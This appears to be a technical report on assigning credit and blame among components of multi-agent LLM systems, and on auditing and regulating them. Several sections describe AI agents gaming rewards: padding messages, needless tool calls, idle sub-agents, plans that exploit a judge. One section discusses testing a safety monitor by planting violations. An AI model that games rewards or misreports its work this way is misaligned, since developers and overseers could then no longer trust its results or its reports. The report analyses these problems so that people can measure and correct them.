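After training, 13.0% of the workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, so removing any one of the other 83% would not have changed the result. Some of the 83% may have zero credit only because another worker found the same fact, so this result does not by itself justify calling fewer workers.

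### Agents that stop contributing

A shared reward can reinforce an agent that does nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this in ReMA, a system where one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the reasoning. ReMA gives every turn in the agents' conversation the same credit, based on the final answer.

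The researchers measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one of its messages and checking how much the predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and it often sent blank replies or copied the planning agent. The system's score on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems, so the loss of influence is stronger evidence than the drop in score.

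Equal credit was only part of the cause. ReMA's training formula also divides each turn's effect by the number of turns in the conversation. A turn therefore has a weight of one half in a two-turn conversation and one quarter in an equally successful four-turn conversation. This favours short conversations, and conversations with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Dr. MAMR, removes this division. It also rewards messages that influence the next one, and rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when this makes a correct answer more likely. These are the average scores on four of their benchmarks, all with the same 7-billion-parameter model:

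| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| ReMA | 41.0 |
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0 |
| Dr. MAMR, still dividing by the number of turns | 45.0 |
| Dr. MAMR without credit for influence | 43.6 |
| Dr. MAMR without rewards for restarting | 47.2 |

Credit for influence made the largest difference, but an agent could influence its partner by confusing it rather than helping it. Only the part of the reward based on the final answer discourages this.

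Developers can't tell from an attribution close to zero whether to drop an agent or train it differently. Over all seven benchmarks, a single trained agent averaged 55.1, ReMA 52.0 and Dr. MAMR 58.4. Dropping ReMA's idle agent and training the other alone would probably have improved the system, but by less than getting both agents to contribute did.

### Choosing a model for each module

Developers who can't retrain a commercial model can still choose where to use it. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMSelector for systems with a fixed set of modules that each call a language model. Ten models can be assigned to six modules in a million ways.

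LLMSelector starts with a random assignment of models to modules and changes one module at a time. For each training task, it tries every model in that module. Another language model, the diagnoser, is given the correct answer and every module's inputs and outputs, and judges how well the module did its job. The module's score is this judgement, plus a weight γ if the system's final answer was right. LLMSelector keeps the highest-scoring model for each task, then adopts the assignment that is best for the most tasks. It continues through the modules until the assignment stops changing or the budget runs out. With ten models to choose from, one pass through six modules tries 60 assignments per task instead of all one million.

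Chen and colleagues prove that this finds the best assignment for the training tasks if, for each task, there is a single best assignment and three further conditions hold:

- The system's result never gets worse when its modules perform better.
- The ranking of models for one module doesn't depend on which models the other modules use.
- A better model in one module doesn't make any other module perform worse.

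They acknowledge that the conditions on modules don't always hold. A self-defeating improvement violates the first condition, and the captioning system's language model violates the third, because it wrote worse sentences when given more accurate verbs.

The next table compares LLMSelector with the best single model out of ten, used in every module, and with DSPy, a library that improves prompts automatically. DSPy used only GPT-4o.

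| Task | Best single model | DSPy | LLMSelector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 89% | 87% | 95% |
| Writing with required concepts | 75% | 71% | 84% |
| Short factual questions | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Checking claims | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Table arithmetic (synthetic) | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Table bias (synthetic) | 44% | 0% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues report gains of 5 to 70 percentage points. The two largest gains come from synthetic tasks. On the other four tasks, LLMSelector beat the best single model by 5 to 9 points. The comparison with DSPy doesn't show that choosing models works better than improving prompts, because LLMSelector could choose from ten models and DSPy had only one.

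The arithmetic task shows why judging modules separately can help. The first module has to find a question in a large table, and the second has to answer it. Every question involves comparing 10.9 with 10.11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right question but got the comparison wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the numbers correctly but often found the wrong question. Using Claude for the first module and Gemini for the second solved every task.

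A search that changed one model at a time and used only the overall score got stuck with GPT-4o mini in both modules. Replacing either one alone didn't improve the score because the other module still failed. The diagnoser could detect that Claude had found the right question even though the final answer was still wrong.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to these choices. In a test on questions that require several searches, *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst planner and the much smaller Ministral 3 8B the best, because Ministral more reliably passed the work on to the solver and its tools. Among combinations of similar quality, the most expensive cost 13 to 32 times as much as the cheapest. *SCOPE* (2026) therefore also accounts for cost when choosing a model for each module.

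### A larger share of a worse system

The bar simulation showed that equal shares can lead agents to lower the system's score. Shapley values can create the same incentive, although the following example is an argument and not an experimental result. Suppose training changes the planner so that it works better alone but worse with the verifier:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 40% | 40% |
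| Planner only | 50% | 70% |
| Verifier only | 45% | 45% |
| Both | 75% | 65% |
| Planner's Shapley value | 20 points | 25 points |
| Planner's difference reward | 30 points | 20 points |

The shop uses both parts, so its success rate has dropped by 10 points, but the planner's Shapley value has risen. Half of that value comes from how the planner performs without the verifier, a version of the agent that no customer uses. The difference reward falls because it counts only the full system. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values as training rewards and argues that they prevent free-riding and inflated credit. They do when dividing a fixed result, but here training the planner changes the result.

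Rewarding intermediate work gives agents more direct ways to game the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes agents that make unnecessary tool calls when the reward counts successful calls, and agents that write longer messages when a judge scores each message. An orchestrator with a bonus for parallel work may start sub-agents that do nothing useful. Zhang collected these patterns from many papers but gives few figures for how much they lower a system's score.

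One remedy is to remove such bonuses before training ends. According to Zhang, Moonshot trained the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 with a reward for the task's result plus two bonuses, one for useful parallel work and one for sub-agents that finish. The weights of both bonuses fall to zero during training, so only the result counts at the end. Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. *Optimas* (2025) instead keeps a separate reward for each module but trains those rewards to agree with the system's overall score.

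### Credit that goes out of date

Even an accurate attribution can go out of date, because it measures a component's contribution alongside particular versions of the others. Suppose the shop measures the verifier's contribution at 25 percentage points, then trains the planner until the agent solves 73% of requests without the verifier and 78% with it, so that the verifier now adds only 5 points. If the shop still relies on the old figure, it may keep running a slow check that adds little, or spend its training budget on the wrong component.

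*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) describes a related problem during training. A teammate's behaviour can change quickly as it learns, which can destabilise the other agent's training or leave one agent idle. The paper's solution has a language model judge each agent's action assuming its teammates will act optimally. The judgement then doesn't change every time a teammate does, but it may reward actions that work only with better teammates than the agent has.

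None of these experiments compares fresh credit with credit from an earlier version of the team, so the case against using old credit still rests mainly on reasoning. CCPO and SHARP avoid the most obvious form of the problem by calculating credit from new attempts during training. LLMSelector returns to earlier modules after changing later ones, but its final assignment still needs rechecking whenever a provider updates a model.

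### When the judge is wrong

Many attributions come from language models that read a trace, and even the best of these judges in late 2026 miss about half of the faulty steps in short traces. Random mistakes mostly slow training down. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and each approval gives a reward of 1. A good plan then receives 0.7 more reward on average than a bad one, compared with 1 more under a perfect judge, so training still moves the planner toward good plans.

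Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because training can exploit them. If the judge approves any plan that quotes the refund policy, the planner can get a perfect reward by quoting the policy and then ignoring it. Zhang warns that a judge from the same model family as the agent may drift with it until the reward carries no useful information. The survey cites no measurement of the resulting loss in performance.

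In Li and colleagues' second method, SEPO, the Thinker and the Solver score themselves and each other, but a limit on the effect of these scores keeps bad judgements from doing much harm. A program first checks the final answer, which earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The agents' scores can change this by at most 0.2, so a wrong answer always earns less than a right one. In 15 comparisons with a shared reward, SEPO scored higher in six, the same in six and lower in three. The limit may also keep good judgements from helping much.

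### When is the overall score enough?

The best argument for training on the overall score alone is that the score measures what developers want. It needs no default action, extra runs or judge, and an agent can't raise it by taking credit from another. Zhang also observes that methods with many intermediate rewards tend to report smaller gains than simpler ones, but treats this as a hypothesis because the papers used different tasks and baselines.

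The overall score works best when a system has few components and developers can easily check the final result many times. In the bar simulation, agents that received the whole score did well in small groups but worse as the groups grew. CCPO's modest gains with two agents fit this pattern.

Component credit helps more in large teams and long tasks. Kimi K2.5 can take up to 1,500 coordinated steps, and a single reward at the end contains very little information about any one of them. Credit also helps when an agent has stopped contributing, or when several components must change before the overall score improves. But its advantage depends on measuring each component's effect in the current system, or on having a judge that accurately assesses that component's work.

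Developers can use component credit to find promising changes and the overall score on new tasks to decide which to keep. But if they require every single change to raise the overall score, they may reject changes that help only in combination. In the table-arithmetic task, putting Claude in the first module improved nothing until Gemini was in the second, so this rule would have rejected the first step towards a perfect system.

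## What can an outside auditor establish, and what should be reported?

The shop's developers can put an old refund tool back into the agent and see what changes. An outside auditor can do this only if the shop and its suppliers provide a working copy of the system. Some auditors get only the agent's answers, and others get its traces but can't rerun it.

### Three levels of access

An auditor with access only to outputs can send test requests and check the results against records that the agent doesn't control, such as a test customer's bank statement. This shows how often the agent succeeds, how often it reports a wrong result as complete, and how both rates vary by type of request. The auditor can also run simple experiments, such as sending pairs of requests that differ only in the delivery date. If the agent pays refunds 45 days after delivery but refuses them at 65 days, its limit is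 between 45 and 65 days, not the 30 days in the shop's policy.

This test doesn't reveal the cause. The planner may have misread the policy, or the retriever may have returned an old version. Sending more requests may not help. A retriever that succeeds 60% of the time and a model that succeeds 50% of the time produce correct answers 30% of the time, and so does a system with the two rates swapped. An auditor who records only whether each answer is right can't tell these systems apart, though the wording of the wrong answers may give clues.

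Full traces show whether the right policy reached the planner and whether the agent checked the customer's identity before it paid, so they can reveal runs that succeeded but broke a rule. Traces that leave out what each component received are much less useful, as the TraceElephant benchmark showed.

An auditor's findings also depend on who chose the traces. Suppose the planner caused 100 of the agent's failures and the retriever caused another 100, but the shop keeps traces only when customers complain. If customers complained about 60 of the planner's failures and 10 of the retriever's, an auditor would blame the planner for 86% of failures instead of 50%. The auditor should draw a random sample from a complete list of runs, and compare that list with an independent count, such as the number of payments. Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct finished tasks from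 the records, then measuring how accurate the reviewers are and how many handoffs they miss.

An auditor who can rerun the system can replace a component and measure the difference. The restored system must behave like the live one, which a replay certificate is meant to show. The result applies only to the versions and requests tested. In the table below, each level of access includes the ones before it.

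| Question | Outputs | Traces | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent pay wrong refunds? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the planner receive the right policy? | No | Yes, if logged | Yes |
| Would a correct plan have prevented this payment? | No | Only as a judgement | Yes, as a probability |
| How much would success fall without the planner? | No | No | Yes |
| Who should have prevented the payment? | No | No | No |

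### Components that belong to different companies

The shop may rent its language model from one company, send payments through another and get delivery dates from a courier's agent. Even if the shop gives an auditor full access to its own system, it can't give access to the systems those companies run.

In their August 2026 analysis, Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no common authority. They describe three ways finding a cause can fail, even within one organisation. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to identify even in a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. In the last case, they argue, investigators can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents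 as a group.

Reid and colleagues treat the first two problems as ones that better record-keeping would solve. This seems too optimistic about the second problem, since TraceElephant's judge missed most faulty steps even with complete traces.

When agents from several companies interact, each company keeps its own records, and an investigator may be unable to join them. The records can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the courier's agent uses "delivered" for the day a parcel reaches the local depot, while the shop's agent uses it for the day the customer receives it. The shop then refuses some refunds that it should pay. Both logs contain the same date, and neither shows that the agents interpret it differently.

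The analysis recommends shared identities for agents, a log that reveals tampering, and records that each company signs cryptographically. A signature commits the company to its record, but Reid and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove the recorded action happened. An auditor would still want to check a signed refund record against the bank's records.

Testing has a similar limit, because no single company can copy the whole system into a test environment. The companies can test it together, or one of them can simulate the others' agents. Reid and colleagues consider simulation less realistic because it depends on assumptions about how the other agents work. They base their recommendations on published research and conversations with industry, but don't test them. Some of the situations they describe are still developing. For example, AI agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of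 Walmart, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

Silent model updates also make auditing harder, because an audit after an update would run the new model instead of the old one. The shop can detect many of these updates by running the same test requests every week, but it can't restore the old model on its own.

Contracts can prevent some of these problems. The shop could ask its supplier to label each model version, announce changes in advance and keep old versions available for an agreed time. It could also require the supplier to keep logs for at least as long as customers can dispute a payment, and to let an auditor read them. A small shop may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, which is one argument for setting them by law.

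### What the EU and the White House accord require

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk AI system and the companies that supply its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the rule probably wouldn't apply to the shop's refund agent.

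The Act's 2024 text applies the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, or from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so suppliers should check the amended text for the current dates. Since August 2, 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have also had to give documentation to the developers who build on them, with an exception for some open-source models.

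The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how the software components feed into each other and to build systems that log events automatically. But it doesn't require anyone to measure how much each component contributes to good or bad outcomes.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They will also form internal safety teams by that date and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

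The companies made these pledges under an accord they signed in September. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The reported terms don't require evidence about individual components or specify how much access the auditors will get.

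Auditors may also need evidence of how well the monitor works, because it is a component too. A month without incidents could mean that the monitor caught every dangerous action or that the model attempted none. To tell the difference, an auditor has to plant violations and see whether the monitor catches them, which is impossible with access to outputs alone.

Companies that want to go further could start with a risk register. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, argue that the EU's Act sets out principles but not specific technical measures. Their framework includes a register that links each risk to a component, a design choice or a capability of the system, and lists recommended controls. One entry describes tools that fail to check a user's permissions before a privileged action. An auditor can use this list of possible risks to decide where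 to look, but it doesn't show what caused a particular failure.

### Causing a failure and being responsible for it

A rerun can show that the planner's misreading caused a wrong refund. Responsibility also depends on who had a duty to prevent it, what they knew and what they had the authority to change. The courier's agent may have caused a wrong refusal by sending the depot date, but the courier did nothing wrong if its contract defines "delivered" that way.

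People's judgements of blame can also change when the facts stay the same. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American adults a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. In one version, a single AI did everything. In another, a language model planned the theft and an "agentic tool" carried it out. Participants rated everyone involved from 0 to 100:

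| Average rating | Single AI | AI in two parts |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the user | 50 | 28 |
| Blame for the AI | 74 | 70 (language model), 79 (tool) |
| Likelihood of the harm without the user | 41 | 31 |

Describing the AI as two parts reduced blame mainly for the user, not for the AI, even though participants rated the harm no more likely without the user. The paper also concludes that people saw the divided AI as less of a cause, based on a rating of 69 compared with 80 for the undivided AI. But the 69 is for the language model alone, and participants rated the tool 78.

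The effect on the user was absent when the user had told the AI to hack the accounts. Blame for the user was then 87 with a single AI and 93 with two parts. The two versions also came from separate experiments with different participants, which may explain some of the differences. Still, the result is a reason for caution when a company explains an incident with a diagram of many components, because the diagram may make the people involved seem less to blame without adding any evidence about what they did.

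An auditor who asks the agents who was responsible may get answers that are a poor guide to how they behave. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), 400 pairs of agents played a game in which going further brought larger rewards but a higher risk of capture. Each agent chose a position, and the pair went to the midpoint. The agents then divided the credit or blame between them.

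Agents claimed slightly more credit for successes than blame for failures, as people do. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing showed less of this bias (a correlation of −0.25). In agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04 after the researchers accounted for the distance between the partners' choices. An agent's judgements of responsibility therefore barely predicted how far it would compromise. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such judgements for oversight.

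The reports carried some information, because agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. The researchers tested only one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and gave the agents written personalities to vary their attitudes to risk. An auditor should treat an agent's explanation as a hypothesis and test it against the logs or with a rerun.

### Attribution by decision maker

Gandhi (2017), in *Attribution Hears a Who!*, summarises a proposal to attribute a pension fund's investment results to the people who made each decision. The analyst first maps who decides what and whom they report to. The report then gives the value each decision maker added, adjusted for risk, and estimates how likely it is to reflect skill rather than luck. This is meant to stop funds from paying large bonuses for one lucky quarter.

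The shop could use the same idea, though this transfer is only an illustration. Its planner combines a supplier's model with a prompt written by the shop's engineers. Suppose the supplier updates the model, and the engineers then write a new prompt. The shop tests each version on a separate sample of 1,000 requests:

| Change | Decision maker | Success rate | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
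| Model update | Supplier | 80% to 74% | −6 points | 1.9 |
| New prompt | Shop's engineers | 74% to 78% | +4 points | 1.9 |
| Planner as a whole | Both | 80% to 78% | −2 points | 1.8 |

Attribution by component assigns the planner a loss of 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Attribution by decision maker assigns a larger loss to the supplier's update and a gain to the engineers' work, both of which exceed two standard errors. The figures depend on the order of the changes, since the new prompt might have added nothing to the old model.

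The adjustment for risk compares the risk a decision maker took with the risk they were allowed to take. If a manager allows automatic refunds up to $50 and an engineer sets the tool's limit at $500, the success rate may rise. A report based only on success would then credit the engineer, even though they exceeded their authority.

This kind of attribution requires records of who authorised what. Reid and colleagues explain that an investigator may identify the agent at fault but be unable to connect it to a person, for example because several teams share one account. They recommend giving each agent a named owner and deciding in advance who is accountable. In one of their examples, a buyer lowers an agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent, which checked the limit only at the start, then agrees to a price above the new limit. The outdated check caused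 the purchase, but an investigator may not be able to tell from the agent's log alone who set the limits or who decided that one check was enough.

### How finance handles disclosure

The CFA Institute's predecessor considered standards for attribution reports in 1997 but dropped the idea because of other priorities. The institute's 2025 guide is a draft for public comment. The committee behind it oversees the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), which are voluntary rules for reporting investment returns.

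The draft advises firms on how to report interaction and which calculation periods to disclose. It also recommends that they show currency effects only if someone at the firm makes currency decisions. Spaulding disagreed, because leaving currency out would make its effects look like the result of choosing shares.

The shop could make the same mistake with a silent model update. Its engineers didn't choose the update, but if the shop left it out of the report, it would attribute the update's effect to whatever the engineers changed that month.

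Investment firms often manage many similar portfolios and show clients the attribution for one of them. The consultation asked whether firms should disclose that their policy for choosing this representative portfolio is available on request. Spaulding said they should, and that they should also disclose whether the figures describe one portfolio or the whole group. AI companies that show an auditor selected traces could also disclose how they chose them.

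Almost everything in the draft is a recommendation. Spaulding counted 150 uses of "should" and three of "must", and only one of those three was a requirement of the guide itself. The draft was for consultation, so any final guide may differ.

### What an AI attribution report should state

No standard yet tells AI developers what to include in an attribution report. The evidence from finance and from AI experiments suggests at least these five items:

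| Item | What to state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The system used for comparison, with the version of every component | The shop's new refund tool solved 30 fewer requests than the old one but 50 more than no tool |
| Order | Whether the figures follow the order of release or average over several orders | The retriever upgrade added 15 points in March, but removing it after the model upgrade would cost 24 |
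| Interaction | Its size, the scale used, and whether it appears separately or within another effect | The verifier adds 25 points with the planner and 5 without it |
| Uncertainty | The number of requests and reruns, a confidence interval, and how many comparisons the investigator tried | If an investigator tests 20 changes that do nothing, one will appear to matter on average |
| Access | Whether the auditor had outputs, traces or reruns, who chose the sample, and which suppliers' records were missing | Without reruns, a statement about what would have happened is a judgement and not a measurement |

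The entry for the shop's verifier could read: "Adding the verifier to an agent with a planner raised success on difficult requests from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points (95% interval 21 to 29, with 1,000 requests per version). Of these, 20 points depend on the planner. The auditor chose the requests at random and reran both versions, but had no access to the model supplier's logs." A manager considering removing the planner could see from this entry that the verifier would then add only about 5 points.
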